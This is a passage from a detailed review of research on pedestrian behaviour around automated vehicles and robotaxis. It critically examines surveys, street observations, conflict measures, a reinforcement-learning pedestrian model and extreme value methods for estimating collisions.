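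By contrast, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles*, found that in some scenarios, but not all, people had a higher intention to cross in front of a fully automated vehicle than in front of a human-driven one. They surveyed people in Australia (493, according to Ye and colleagues) about crossing in risky situations. Their questionnaire was based on the theory of planned behaviour, in which an intention depends on a person's attitude, what they think others would approve of, and how much control they feel they have. Greater trust was also associated with higher intentions to cross.

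In a Chinese survey of 589 people, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2024, *Impact of risk perception and trust in autonomous vehicles*) found that those who trusted AVs more were also more willing to cross. They showed people videos and fitted a model that estimates trust and perceived risk from questionnaire answers, along with the influence of both on the choice to cross. The link between trust and crossing comes from comparing different people, and those who trust new machines may simply be bolder in traffic. Randomly assigning the description of the car avoids this problem, because bold and timid people end up in both groups.

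### Why the answers point in different directions

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the kind of crossing people had in mind. Drivers are already supposed to yield at a marked crosswalk, so the belief that a computer follows the rules adds little reassurance there, and any failure to yield looks worse. In a risky crossing, pedestrians may be relying on the driver to notice them and brake, so Millard-Ball's argument that they will cross more boldly is stronger there.

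The American stop sign differs from the other two crossings because the car is already standing still. Pedestrians have to judge whether it is about to move off, which a driver could settle with a nod. Participants in the Gothenburg garage were uneasy at the same point. All three results could therefore be right for their own kind of crossing, but this explanation is untested because none of these surveys asked the same people about all three crossings.

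The questions differ as well. Gill and colleagues' participants rated a stranger who had already crossed unharmed, and they had to guess how the stranger felt. Someone can find crossing in front of an AV a little less comfortable and still step out at the same moment, so a loss of comfort equivalent to 0.4 s doesn't mean that pedestrians would wait for a gap 0.4 s longer.

The effect was larger in the American studies, where each person read about only one kind of car, than in British Columbia, where everyone saw both labels. This is the reverse of what one might expect, since people who saw both labels could have guessed that the researchers were interested in the difference and answered accordingly. The American effect was probably larger because Winter and colleagues' participants had little other information, while viewers in British Columbia could see how fast the car came, how close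 it got and how the encounter ended. A pedestrian can also see a car's speed and distance, so the video result is probably the better guide to how much a belief about the car matters on the street.

### From what people say to what they do

*Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2022) describes a common prediction that pedestrians will feel less vulnerable around AVs and will therefore take more risks. Questionnaires can measure how vulnerable people feel, but whether feeling less vulnerable leads them to take more risks is a separate question. In the Delft and Leeds experiments, the "self-driving" panels and the distracted driver had a far larger effect on what people said than on when they chose to cross.

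*Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality* suggests that people can also be bolder when stating a decision to cross than when acting on it, since participants who didn't physically cross had shorter critical gaps. Ye and colleagues raise the same doubt about written questionnaires, which don't require people to match what they see to how they move. They describe a study by Liu and Tung (2014), in which 32 people watched filmed traffic and pressed a key to show when they would cross. Older participants made the same choices as younger ones, although they walked more slowly and would have had less time to spare.

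Answers can also err towards caution. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports an online survey about cars that need no human driver. In it, 41% of respondents said they would wait for the car to stop before crossing, 7% said they wouldn't cross at all, and 0.65% said they would cross immediately. The percentages fit a sample of 153 people, so 0.65% is one person. When the car had an external display, 8.5% said they would cross immediately.

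On real streets, pedestrians often start crossing before a yielding car has stopped, so many of these respondents may be more cautious in their answers than they are when crossing. The researchers asked only about AVs, and people might give the same answers about a car with a driver. A comparison between the two kinds of car is still valid if people overstate or understate their caution equally for both. It is not valid if the word "driverless" makes people answer more cautiously than they would act, which could account for part of the American reluctance at the stop sign.

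## Pedestrians and automated vehicles observed on public streets

Surveys record what people expect to do, so researchers have also used cameras and observers to record what pedestrians actually do on streets where AVs run on trial or in service. Unlike the hidden-driver cars, these vehicles drive themselves, but researchers have even less control than at Stanford over who meets which vehicle and how it approaches. Most of the AVs in these studies are small electric shuttles that carry a staff member and move more slowly than ordinary cars.

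### Driverless pods in Greenwich

In 2018, four pods carried passengers along a 3.4 km route in Greenwich, London, partly on a path that only pedestrians and cyclists had used before. Each pod was 3.7 m long, had "driverless" written on it and travelled at 15 km/h. Its reflective windows hid the people inside. For Hulse's study, two inconspicuously dressed observers took turns noting how people reacted. They recorded 66 encounters with people crossing at an unmarked junction and 264 passing encounters, in which a pod and a pedestrian, jogger or cyclist met head-on or one came up behind the other.

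Only 11% of the people at the junction waited for the pod to pass. Another 48% crossed in front of it, and 41% set out as it approached and then walked round the back. Hulse compares these people with pedestrians in earlier studies of HDVs at unmarked crossing places:

| Behaviour | Near pods in Greenwich | Near HDVs in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't wait for the vehicle to pass | 89% | 60–65% |
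| Were inattentive, for example looking at a phone | 17% | 42% |
| Hesitated after stepping out | 15% | 41% stopped, 11% stepped back |
| Sped up while crossing | 9% | 21–32% |

People in Greenwich waited less, hesitated less and were more attentive. Hulse infers that most of them stepped out confidently, knowing that the pod was there. Some lost that confidence, as 19% of those who crossed in front of it sped up on the way.

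The earlier studies took place on other roads with other vehicles, and the pods' low speed could explain much of the difference. Of the people who crossed in front, 53% did so with the pod 10 m away or less. It would have reached them within 2.4 s, a gap that most people refuse in front of a car. But a pod can stop within 10 m by braking at only 0.87 m/s², about as gently as the car did in the gentler of the two Alcalá conditions. Walking behind a pod also takes little extra time, because it passes in less than a second. People might have treated a van driven along the path at 15 km/h the same way, but the path had no other motor traffic for comparison.

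Hulse concludes that the results don't support Millard-Ball's prediction of bolder pedestrians. Part of the evidence is a survey of 267 local people before the trial, who thought pedestrians were about as likely to become casualties around AVs as around human-driven vehicles. Millard-Ball's argument requires people to feel safer around AVs, which these respondents did not. However, they had not yet encountered a pod, and they were not the people the observers watched. The crossing figures look more like boldness than caution, even if the low speed accounts for all of it.

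Pedestrians appeared cautious in passing encounters with pods. When a pod came head-on, 95% of people moved aside, compared with 73% when it came from behind. People in groups gave way less often than people on their own. Most moved towards the open side of the path, away from a construction hoarding. When no pods were around, 54% of people kept to the middle or spread out across the path. According to Hulse, pedestrians had priority over drivers in 52–53% of encounters in a shared street in New Zealand and in 65% in a station car park in Leeds.

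De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues (2022), in *Interact or counteract?*, found much the same on the Oslo waterfront. Pedestrians moved out of the way in more than 90% of about 200 head-on encounters with an automated shuttle, and in 85% of 53 encounters in which it came from behind. The shuttles followed a programmed path and could only slow down or stop, so pedestrians who wanted to get past had to step aside, whereas a driver could have steered round them. An AV that can't steer round people will therefore make them step aside more often, whatever they believe about it.

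### Measuring conflicts at an Italian zebra crossing

There was no human-driven traffic to compare with the shuttles in these passing encounters in Greenwich or on the Oslo waterfront. In *Evaluating unsignalized crosswalk safety in the age of autonomous vehicles*, Avignone, Bassani and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of vehicle at the same zebra crossing, which had no traffic lights and was near a hospital in an Italian city. They filmed one lane from a pole 10.8 m high for a total of 24 hours over eight afternoons. They recorded 168 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle, 33 with an automated shuttle and 135 with human-driven cars, vans and buses.

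Software tracked each pedestrian and vehicle about 30 times a second and mapped their positions onto an overhead view of the street. It treated the vehicle as a rectangle of a standard size for its type and the pedestrian as a point. For each moment, the researchers calculated how the pedestrian was moving relative to the vehicle. If that movement would carry the pedestrian into the rectangle, the two were on a collision course, and the time to collision (TTC) was the distance between them along that path divided by their relative speed.

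Suppose a shuttle travels at 4 m/s and its front is 10 m short of a pedestrian's path. She is 3.5 m from the shuttle's centre line and walks towards that line at 1.4 m/s. Their relative speed is √(4² + 1.4²) = 4.24 m/s and the distance between them is √(10² + 3.5²) = 10.6 m, so the time to collision (TTC) is 2.5 s. If the shuttle slows to 2 m/s, it takes 5 s to reach her path. By then she is 3.5 m beyond the centre line, so they are no longer on a collision course and TTC is undefined.

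The researchers rated each encounter by its lowest time to collision. They classed a value below 1.5 s as a serious conflict and a value from 1.5 to 3 s as a slight one. They also counted a post-encroachment time of 3 s or less as a conflict. They note that these thresholds vary between studies.

| Measure | Automated shuttle | HDVs |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 33 | 135 |
| Vehicle failed to give way | 0% | 20% |
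| Lowest TTC, average | 3.66 s | 2.89 s |
| Lowest TTC, smallest in any encounter | 1.82 s | 0.33 s |
| PET, average | 7.65 s | 2.00 s |
| PET, smallest in any encounter | 4.18 s | 0.65 s |
| Pedestrian stopped for more than 1 s | 12% | 24% |

All the serious conflicts involved HDVs. A test comparing the two sets of lowest TTCs as a whole found no significant difference (p = 0.415), but that test is poor at detecting differences among the very lowest values, which matter most for safety. The published average and spread suggest that roughly one in ten encounters with HDVs was serious. If the same were true of the shuttle, the chance of seeing no serious conflict in 33 encounters would be 0.9³³, or about 3%. The shuttle therefore probably had a lower rate of serious conflicts, but the evidence is moderate, and its true rate could still be as high as 10%.

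The difference in PET is far larger and statistically clear, but it mostly reflects how long each vehicle waited before moving off. The shuttle waited until the pedestrian had finished crossing and then pulled away slowly, while human drivers left as soon as the pedestrian was out of their way. If a driver stops for a pedestrian and sets off 2 s after she has cleared the lane, the PET is 2 s, which counts as a conflict here even though nobody was in danger.

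Avignone and colleagues attribute the differences in these measures mainly to the shuttle's low speed and gentle acceleration, which its supplier had set for the trial. These settings explain the vehicle's behavior, but the stops are better evidence of how pedestrians behaved.

### Why pedestrians stopped less in front of the shuttle

The researchers counted pedestrians as stopped when their speed fell below 0.3 m/s. Stops longer than a second occurred in 4 of the 33 encounters with the shuttle and in about 32 of the 135 with human-driven vehicles. They conclude that the shuttle's predictable behaviour made people more confident. Avignone, Bassani and colleagues repeat this explanation in *Comparative Conflict Analysis between Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles with Pedestrians*, a shorter account published in March 2026.

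The difference of 11 percentage points could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −2 to +25 points. It could also come from human drivers who did not yield, which happened in 27 of the 135 encounters (20%). A pedestrian usually has to stop when a driver cuts in front of her. If all 27 of those encounters included a long stop, only about 5 of the other 108 (5%) did, which would be a lower share than with the shuttle.

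The researchers didn't separate the stops by whether the vehicle gave way. Doing so would show whether people hesitated less for a yielding shuttle than for a yielding driver, a more direct test of whether they treat AVs differently. Local people also knew the shuttle might come, because the project had advertised it around the neighbourhood.

The shuttle's perfect record of giving way is not typical either. In Oslo, De Ceunynck and colleagues found that shuttles gave way to pedestrians in 74% of 78 encounters at one junction and 50% of 32 encounters at a crossing by the cruise terminal. Human drivers gave way in 69% and 50% of encounters at the same places. A pedestrian who learned from experience would expect different behavior from AVs in the two cities.

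### Hesitation in front of turning cars

Elayan and Kontar (2025), in *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior*, looked for hesitation at four junctions with traffic lights in Washington, D.C., using a public dataset in which twelve overhead cameras tracked every road user. The AVs only turned left, so the researchers compared them with left-turning HDVs. Vehicles turning left often cross the path of pedestrians.

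They defined hesitation as walking faster than 0.5 m/s, slowing down for several video frames and then speeding up again, while a left-turning vehicle is within 15 m. They found 23 cases, 14 near HDVs and 9 near AVs. The definition leaves out anyone who turned back, and it may include people who slowed for some other reason, such as another pedestrian in their way.

Elayan and Kontar call the nine AV cases worrying because the dataset contains few AVs. They may be right, but they don't report how many encounters pedestrians had with each kind of vehicle, so the counts can't show whether hesitation was more common near AVs or HDVs.

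The paper gives enough detail to estimate roughly how many turns the AVs made. The data list 28 AVs by identification number, although some could be the same car passing again. Fourteen made all four left turns, for a total of 56. The other 14 covered only part of the route and could have made at most three full turns each, or 42 more. Nine hesitations in 56 to 98 turns is about 9 to 16 per 100 turns.

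The rate for HDVs depends on how many of them turned left. The totals in this table are invented:

| Left turns by HDVs | Hesitations per 100 turns by HDVs | Compared with 9 to 16 for AVs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | About the same |
| 150 | 9.3 | About the same, or lower |
| 300 | 4.7 | About half, or less |
| 600 | 2.3 | A quarter, or less |

If drivers made 300 turns, the smaller count of nine would mean that pedestrians hesitated at least twice as often in front of AVs. Even turns are only a substitute for encounters, because nobody was crossing at some of them. A proper count could be made from the public file for *Third Generation Simulation Data (TGSIM) Foggy Bottom Trajectories*, which gives the position, speed and acceleration of pedestrians, AVs and ordinary cars.

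Even if the number of encounters were known, 23 hesitations would leave a lot of uncertainty. Nine of the 23 (39%) occurred near AVs, but the 95% interval for that share runs from about 20% to 61%.

Elayan and Kontar suggest that pedestrians hesitated because they couldn't tell that the AV was going to yield. In several cases the pedestrian began to slow as the AV entered the junction at a steady speed. They write that human drivers often slowed earlier when approaching someone crossing, which pedestrians took as a sign that they could go. This fits Markkula and colleagues' description of yielding drivers, who tend to brake harder than they need to.

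But elsewhere in the paper, Elayan and Kontar report that AVs generally began slowing *earlier* than HDVs during left turns, and slowed more smoothly. Both observations could be partly right if the AVs' early slowing was too gentle for pedestrians to notice. The human drivers' advantage would then be that their braking was easier to see. Pedestrians in the Alcalá experiment, however, felt safest when the car braked gently, which weighs against this explanation. Testing it would require comparing how vehicles slowed in encounters with and without hesitation, but Elayan and Kontar describe the braking mainly in cases where people hesitated.

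The Washington PET results also differ from the Italian ones. In Washington, AVs had more encounters per vehicle with a PET under 5 s than HDVs did, and their PETs tended to be shorter. The two teams calculated PET differently, and the vehicles were in different situations. The Italian shuttle waited at a zebra crossing for the pedestrian to finish, while the Washington AVs passed behind pedestrians in the middle of a turn. A single figure is therefore unlikely to describe how closely AVs pass pedestrians.

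### Twenty minutes among robotaxis

Pedestrians' behavior around AVs may change with repeated encounters. Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, had 33 people repeatedly cross a road in a zone of southern China where commercial robotaxis operate. The 15 m zebra crossing had no traffic light, and the traffic included cars, buses, trucks and AVs. An extra AV from the robotaxi company Pony.ai drove back and forth throughout, with a safety driver who never intervened. A light on the roof of each AV showed that it was in automated mode.

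Participants had 20 minutes to cross as many times as they could, judging for themselves when it was safe. They answered a questionnaire about their trust in AVs before and after the crossings. Chang and colleagues report that trust rose, particularly among people who were comfortable with the idea of interacting with AVs as pedestrians. Each extra point of comfort on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.69 points more trust before and 0.82 points more afterwards.

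The size of the average rise in trust is unclear because the paper gives these slopes but no average scores. Its table lists the effect of time as non-significant (p = 0.2), but this doesn't show that average trust stayed the same. The model lets the change in trust depend on comfort, so the listed effect is for someone with a comfort score of zero, which is below the scale's minimum of 1.

Chang and colleagues treat comfort as a trait that shaped how trust grew, but participants filled in the comfort questionnaire after the crossings, so a good experience could have raised both their comfort and their trust. The researchers also found higher trust among people who said they often made mistakes as pedestrians, such as crossing without checking for traffic. They suggest that careless people trust AVs more because AVs respond safely to their mistakes, but the final model links carelessness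 to overall trust, not to how much trust rose during the 20 minutes.

No group crossed only among human-driven cars, so part of any rise may come from answering the same questions twice or from spending 20 minutes there without being hurt. The experimenters also introduced the Pony.ai car as a fully unmanned vehicle, which may have encouraged participants to think about trust.

It is still unknown whether people crossed differently as they gained experience, because the paper reports only the questionnaires. A drone also recorded the path of every pedestrian and vehicle, which should show whether participants began to accept shorter gaps in front of AVs after ten minutes but not in front of ordinary cars in the same traffic. That pattern would be much better evidence of habituation (a change in behaviour through repeated exposure) than a higher trust score, because trust doesn't reliably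 predict crossing.

### Stepping out on purpose

A pedestrian who is sure that an AV will stop may be tempted to step in front of it on purpose. In September 2026, according to Carscoops' *PSA*, someone filmed a man hiding behind a pole and then jumping into the street in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The car stopped, and he ran alongside it and stepped out again. He later made two similar attempts, the last without entering the road. A Jeep stuck behind the Cybercab had to change lanes to get past.

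In Greenwich, Hulse's observers saw a young man notice a pod behind him and deliberately stay in front, forcing it to follow slowly until he made an aggressive remark and let it through. These incidents show that people sometimes test or obstruct AVs, and the Jeep shows that other drivers can become involved. They can't show how often this happens, because people film and share such behaviour for being unusual and don't post clips of pedestrians simply letting a robotaxi pass.

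De Ceunynck and colleagues filmed five places along the Oslo shuttle route between May and November 2019, and two trained coders marked any behaviour that took advantage of the shuttles or bullied them. They found 21 cases among pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooter riders. Some pedestrians deliberately stepped in front of a shuttle, some cyclists rode straight at one and swerved late, and an e-scooter rider circled one. The encounter types analysed in detail included about 1,600 encounters in total, so such behaviour occurred in roughly 1% of encounters.

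Filming can also miss the people who interfere with a shuttle most persistently. The operator told the researchers about a cyclist who for a time rode close past a shuttle almost every day to make it stop, but this happened outside the filming periods.

The Oslo study provides less evidence on whether people grew bolder over the months. The 21 cases were too few to show a trend. At the main junction, the share of encounters in which the shuttle gave way to pedestrians didn't change significantly between the three filming periods. If pedestrians had learned to step out and force it to stop, that share should have risen. But the 78 encounters averaged about 26 per period, too few to reveal a moderate change. The researchers also didn't follow individuals, and many people at the waterfront were tourists who may have met the shuttle only once.

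One reason De Ceunynck and colleagues give for why people might not exploit AVs is that they doubt chicken is the right model. In chicken, a player who yields does best if the other yields too, but on the road this produces a stand-off in which both lose time. The researchers prefer the Leader game, in which going first is still best but letting the other go first is better than a stand-off. A pedestrian in that game has less reason to treat giving way as a defeat, although she would still rather go first if she were sure the vehicle would stop.

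Their other reason is that people can only learn to exploit a vehicle that reliably gives way, and the Oslo shuttles did not give way in a quarter to a half of encounters at the pedestrian crossings. Interviews in the same project fit this fairly well, since pedestrians reported no tendency to behave less considerately towards the shuttles, though some cyclists in Oslo did.

By this reasoning, pedestrians are most likely to grow bolder on streets where AVs always stop. The Italian shuttle gave way every time, but pedestrians had only eight afternoons to learn that. People in robotaxi districts have longer exposure and can meet the same fleet every day. A useful study would film the same crossings there for a year or more and compare the gaps that people accept in front of AVs and human-driven cars at similar speeds. If people grew bolder only near AVs, the season or a general change in how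 people cross would be an unlikely explanation.

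## Evasive manoeuvres recorded by test vehicles

The overhead cameras in Washington recorded only 23 hesitations, too few to compare AVs with HDVs. Test vehicles collect far more data. Cars such as those used for Argoverse 2 track the vehicles and pedestrians around them many times a second, and companies have published well over a thousand hours of these tracks. Researchers can search them for moments when a pedestrian had to stop, hurry or step back.

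The tracks cover people who met the recording vehicle and people who met the ordinary cars around it. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups in the same cities, but most who use such recordings study only the people who met the recording vehicle.

### Choosing the near-collisions

*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares how pedestrians avoid AVs and HDVs, using Argoverse 2, a dataset of 250,000 scenes from six American cities. Each scene lasts 11 s and gives positions ten times a second. Pu and colleagues treat the recording vehicle as the AV and every other vehicle as an HDV, although the data fields they list don't show whether a person or a computer was driving. They suggest that pedestrians may recognise the recording vehicle by its two lidar units and nine cameras, but the tracks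 can't show whether anyone did.

To choose events, the researchers first kept every pedestrian and vehicle whose recorded paths came within 0.1 m of each other, even if one passed the spot several seconds after the other. This excludes pedestrians who stepped back and never crossed the vehicle's path, so some of the clearest evasive manoeuvres are missing. It may also favour slow vehicles, because the recorded positions of a car travelling at 10 m/s are 1 m apart, and a pedestrian can easily walk between two of them without coming within 0.1 m of either.

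The second step uses a TTC that allows for curved paths. The usual calculation assumes both road users move straight ahead, which works badly for a turning car. Pu and colleagues fit a circular arc to three successive vehicle positions and a curve to the pedestrian's positions, extend both into the future, and look for a point where the vehicle and pedestrian would touch. The TTC is the time the vehicle needs to reach that point along its arc. For example, a car turning left at 4 m/s, with 14 m of its arc left before it would hit a pedestrian, has a TTC of 3.5 s. A straight-line calculation might predict that the car will miss the pedestrian, and so give no value.

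Pu and colleagues counted a pair as a safety-critical event when its curved-path time to collision (TTC) stayed below 5 s for ten positions in a row, or one second. They found 411 events with the recording vehicle and 2,404 with other vehicles, lasting about 2.2 s on average in both groups. The 5 s limit is generous compared with that of Avignone and colleagues, who counted a TTC as a conflict only at 3 s or less, so many of these events may have been ordinary crossings in front of a car that was already slowing.

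The main results come from two different sources. Some describe the people in the recordings, and the rest describe simulated pedestrians.

| Result | Recording vehicle | Other vehicles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean walking speed | 1.08 m/s | 1.28 m/s | Recordings |
| Mean acceleration of pedestrians | 1.38 m/s² | 2.91 m/s² | Recordings |
| Reaction time | Shorter | Longer | Calculated from recordings |
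| Events in which the pedestrian yields | 46.07% | 37.15% | Simulation |
| Conflict rate at the highest speeds | 77% | 85% | Simulation |

### Slower walking near the recording vehicle

The difference in walking speed is the best supported of these results. People near the recording vehicle walked 0.20 m/s (16%) more slowly than people near other vehicles. If each event counts as one independent walker, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.13 to 0.27 m/s, so chance is unlikely to explain it. At those speeds, crossing a 3.5 m lane takes 3.2 s in front of the recording vehicle and 2.7 s in front of another vehicle.

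But pedestrians may walk more slowly either because they distrust the vehicle and want to see what it does, or because they are sure it will stop and have no reason to hurry. The faster walking in front of AVs in KC and colleagues' virtual crossings was just as ambiguous. The recording vehicle may also have braked earlier than the cars around it, which would have given people more time to cross.

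The acceleration figures are harder to believe. The average of 2.91 m/s² would take a person from standing to a normal walk in half a second, and the standard deviation is 5.82 m/s². Pu and colleagues say they removed records with accelerations above 7 m/s², but values between 0 and 7 with a mean of 2.91 can't have a standard deviation above about 3.5, so the filter almost certainly wasn't applied to these figures. Some of the extreme values are probably tracking errors, and there seem to be more of them near the other vehicles.

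### What the reaction time measures

This matters for the reaction times, because Pu and colleagues calculate them from accelerations. They compare the pedestrian's acceleration at one moment with the vehicle's acceleration at each earlier moment, and use the delay that gives the closest match as the reaction time. They ignore moments when the pedestrian's acceleration barely changes.

The method comes from research on cars following one another, where it makes sense because a driver brakes a moment after the car in front does, so the second car's acceleration is roughly a delayed copy of the first's. A pedestrian crossing in front of a car doesn't copy the car's acceleration. For example, a car might brake at 2 m/s², and a waiting pedestrian might take this as her cue and step out 0.6 s later, accelerating across the road at 1 m/s².

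- Compared with the car's braking, her acceleration differs by √(2² + 1²) = 2.2 m/s², because the two point in different directions.
- Compared with the moment before the car braked, when its acceleration was zero, hers differs by only 1 m/s².

The closest match is therefore a moment before the car braked, so the method gives a delay longer than her actual reaction time of 0.6 s. It would also give a delay for someone who never noticed the car.

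Pu and colleagues calculated 411 reaction times from events with the recording vehicle and another 411 from a random sample of events with other vehicles. Near the recording vehicle, most fell between 0.4 and 0.8 s. Near the other vehicles, they were longer on average and more widely and irregularly distributed. Noisier tracks in the events with other vehicles could produce this pattern, because the best-matching delay becomes close to random when the accelerations are mostly error.

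The published test of this difference is inconsistent with the sample size. Pu and colleagues report a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two groups' cumulative distributions, of 0.0813 and a p-value below 0.001. With 411 values in each group, the gap must be a multiple of 1/411, and 0.0813 isn't one (33/411 is 0.0803 and 34/411 is 0.0827). A gap of about that size would also give a p-value of about 0.13, which is not significant. Their other p-values would be right if each group had about 5,000 values, so the test probably used about a dozen values from each event and treated them as independent.

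Pu and colleagues also ran a t-test on the average reaction times, which gave a statistic of −9.05. If this test also used about 5,000 values per group, the averages differ by only about 0.18 standard deviations. With 411 independent values per group, a difference of that size would give a t-statistic of about 2.6 and a p-value of about 0.01, so there may be a small real difference in what the method measures. Pu and colleagues note that a shorter reaction time doesn't necessarily mean less caution.

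### Two simulated pedestrians

Pu and colleagues then trained two computer models of a pedestrian, one on the events with the recording vehicle and the other on the events with other vehicles. Both have the same design, which uses deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a score. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program takes six numbers that describe the encounter: the distance between pedestrian and vehicle, the pedestrian's speed, and the difference between their speeds, each measured in two directions. It also uses the preceding second of the encounter.
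2. A neural network turns these numbers into an acceleration for the simulated pedestrian.
3. The program moves the pedestrian forward by a tenth of a second and moves the vehicle to its next *recorded* position.
4. The program gives the pedestrian a score. The score falls as her speed departs from that of the real pedestrian at the same moment. She loses 200 points for a collision and gains 100 for reaching her destination.
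5. A second network estimates the total score that each action will eventually lead to, and the program adjusts the first network towards actions with higher totals.

Pu and colleagues trained the model for 3,000 rounds on 80% of the events and tested it on the rest. The simulated pedestrians were on average about 0.65 m from the real ones, and 1.12 m away at the end of the track. Simpler models had much larger errors. The typical error in speed along one direction was still 0.62 m/s, about three times the 0.20 m/s difference in walking speed between the two groups. Such errors can average out over many events, but they make the model an imprecise tool for detecting a difference that small.

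Neither model includes information about the type of vehicle, its sensors, the crossing or the traffic lights. The models differ only because they were trained on different events, so any difference between those events can affect them. Pu and colleagues trained separate models to attribute differences in behaviour to vehicle type, but this design can't separate the effect of vehicle type from those of street layout or driving style.

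### Swapping the pedestrians

Pu and colleagues applied each model to the tracks of the other kind of vehicle to see what a pedestrian used to one kind would do near the other. If the swap worked as intended, the simulated pedestrians should keep their usual behaviour. Those from the model trained on people near the recording vehicle should walk a little more slowly than the real people near other cars, and those from the other model should walk a little faster than the real people near the recording vehicle.

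| Vehicle tracks | Real pedestrians' mean speed (standard deviation) | Pedestrian model from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles | 1.28 m/s (0.72) | 1.20 m/s (1.17) |
| Recording vehicle | 1.08 m/s (0.62) | 2.17 m/s (3.05) |

The changes are in the expected directions, but their reported sizes are inconsistent. On the other vehicles' tracks, the swapped model was slower by 0.08 m/s, or about 6%, but the paper's text gives the reduction as 14.7%. The text also gives the rise in variability as 25.7%, while the standard deviations in the table show a rise of 62.5%.

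The second row has a larger problem. People near other vehicles averaged 1.28 m/s, so a model that had learned their behaviour should produce a similar speed. Its simulated pedestrians instead averaged 2.17 m/s, a jogging pace, with a standard deviation larger than the mean, which implies that some moved at speeds no pedestrian reaches. Pu and colleagues describe these pedestrians as faster and more assertive, but it is more likely that the model performed badly on combinations of distance and speed that were rare in its training data.

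Pu and colleagues also compared each swapped model with real people, which is the wrong comparison because any difference mixes the effect of the swap with the model's own errors. They could have separated the two by running both models on both sets of tracks and comparing the models with each other. Any difference between the models on identical tracks would then have to come from what they had learned.

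### Conflicts in the simulation

Finally, Pu and colleagues used each model with its own kind of vehicle to generate more events, which gave 29,934 sequences per vehicle type in which the TTC stayed below 5 s. This large number makes the simulated percentages precise but adds no information about real pedestrians. All of the first model's information about people near the recording vehicle came from about 330 events.

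Pu and colleagues counted a sequence as a conflict if the time to collision fell below 2 s at any point, and grouped the sequences by the initial speeds of the pedestrian and the vehicle. When both were slower than 1.5 m/s, 18 to 30% of sequences with the recording vehicle were conflicts. When both were faster than 3.5 m/s, the rates were 77% with the recording vehicle and 85% with other vehicles, a gap of 8 percentage points, although the paper's text has a gap of 10 to 15 points at high speeds.

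These highest rates apply to an odd situation, in which a pedestrian running at more than 12.6 km/h meets a car that is hardly any faster. The more typical simulated events are odd as well, since pedestrians in the largest group of sequences with the recording vehicle moved at 2.0 to 2.5 m/s, about twice the 1.08 m/s that real people averaged near it. The simulation therefore no longer matches the behaviour it was supposed to expand on.

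The simulated vehicles also can't respond to the simulated pedestrians. Each vehicle replays its recorded track, including any braking its driver or computer did for the real pedestrian. If the simulated pedestrian steps out a second sooner than the real one did, the car won't brake sooner, and if she stays on the kerb, it may still brake. Real crossings depend on pedestrians and vehicles adjusting to each other, but a conflict rate from this simulation shows how often a pedestrian model gets close to a car that doesn't react.

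The yielding results have the same weakness. Pu and colleagues counted a pedestrian as yielding if she slowed by at least 0.5 m/s or stepped back at least 0.3 m while the vehicle barely braked. They counted the vehicle as yielding if it braked hard, or lost at least 35% of its speed, while the pedestrian kept going. Pedestrians yielded in 46.07% of events with the recording vehicle and 37.15% of events with other vehicles, which Pu and colleagues interpret as greater caution towards AVs.

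The breakdown by speed points the other way. Pu and colleagues divided the events at 3.5 m/s for vehicles and 1.9 m/s for pedestrians:

| Initial speeds | Pedestrian yields to recording vehicle | Pedestrian yields to other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Fast vehicle, slow pedestrian | 73.6% | 77.5% |
| Slow vehicle, fast pedestrian | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| All events | 46.07% | 37.15% |

In both situations, pedestrians yielded slightly less often to the recording vehicle, although the totals show the opposite. A difference in the mix of situations could explain this, but it would have to be a strange mix. According to the paper, most events with the recording vehicle involved a slow vehicle and a fast pedestrian. If these made up just over half of the events, pedestrians must have yielded in about 90% of the rest to bring the total to 46%. Yet they yielded in 73.6% of events with a fast vehicle and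 a slow pedestrian, and in about 38% when both were slow. The total of 46.07% is therefore not good evidence of caution, even within the simulation.

### Estimating collisions from near misses

Extreme value theory, like simulation, can help when real collisions are scarce. This branch of statistics estimates how often a very rare event will happen from how often less extreme versions of it happen. Engineers use it to estimate the height of floods larger than any yet seen from records of smaller ones, and road safety researchers can use it to estimate how often collisions will happen from records of near misses.

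Take PET as the measure, so that a collision corresponds to a PET of zero. The researcher chooses a threshold, say 2 s, and keeps only the encounters below it. For each of them, *y* is the amount by which the PET falls short of the threshold, so a PET of 1.4 s gives *y* = 0.6 s. If the threshold is strict enough, the theory predicts that these shortfalls will follow a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution. The share of near misses with a shortfall greater than *y* is

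(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

where *σ* sets the typical size of the shortfalls and *ξ* sets how quickly the curve dies away. When *ξ* is negative, the curve reaches zero at a definite point and larger shortfalls are impossible. Putting *y* = 2 s into the formula gives the chance that a near miss turns out to be a collision.

In this invented example, a fleet has 200 near misses in 1,000 km, with *σ* = 0.5 s. Only *ξ* changes between the rows.

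| *ξ* | Chance that a near miss is a collision | Collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.20 | 0.00032 | 64 |
| −0.10 | 0.0060 | About 1,200 |

A small change in *ξ* shifts the predicted number of collisions from zero to more than a thousand. Researchers estimate *ξ* from the near misses, and with a few dozen of them the estimate can easily be off by 0.1. Extreme value estimates therefore tend to have very wide intervals. They also depend on the threshold, because a strict one leaves few events to fit and a loose one includes ordinary crossings that the curve doesn't describe.

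Lanzaro, Sayed and Fu (2023) applied this approach to both kinds of vehicle in *A comparison of pedestrian behavior in interactions with autonomous and human-driven vehicles*. The method suits this comparison because a researcher can let *σ* depend on vehicle type and on other factors, such as speed or whether the vehicle is turning, and then check whether type still matters after accounting for the others. But PET and TTC also depend on how the vehicle moves, so the pedestrians' own movements need a separate analysis.

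### Predicted collisions with AVs

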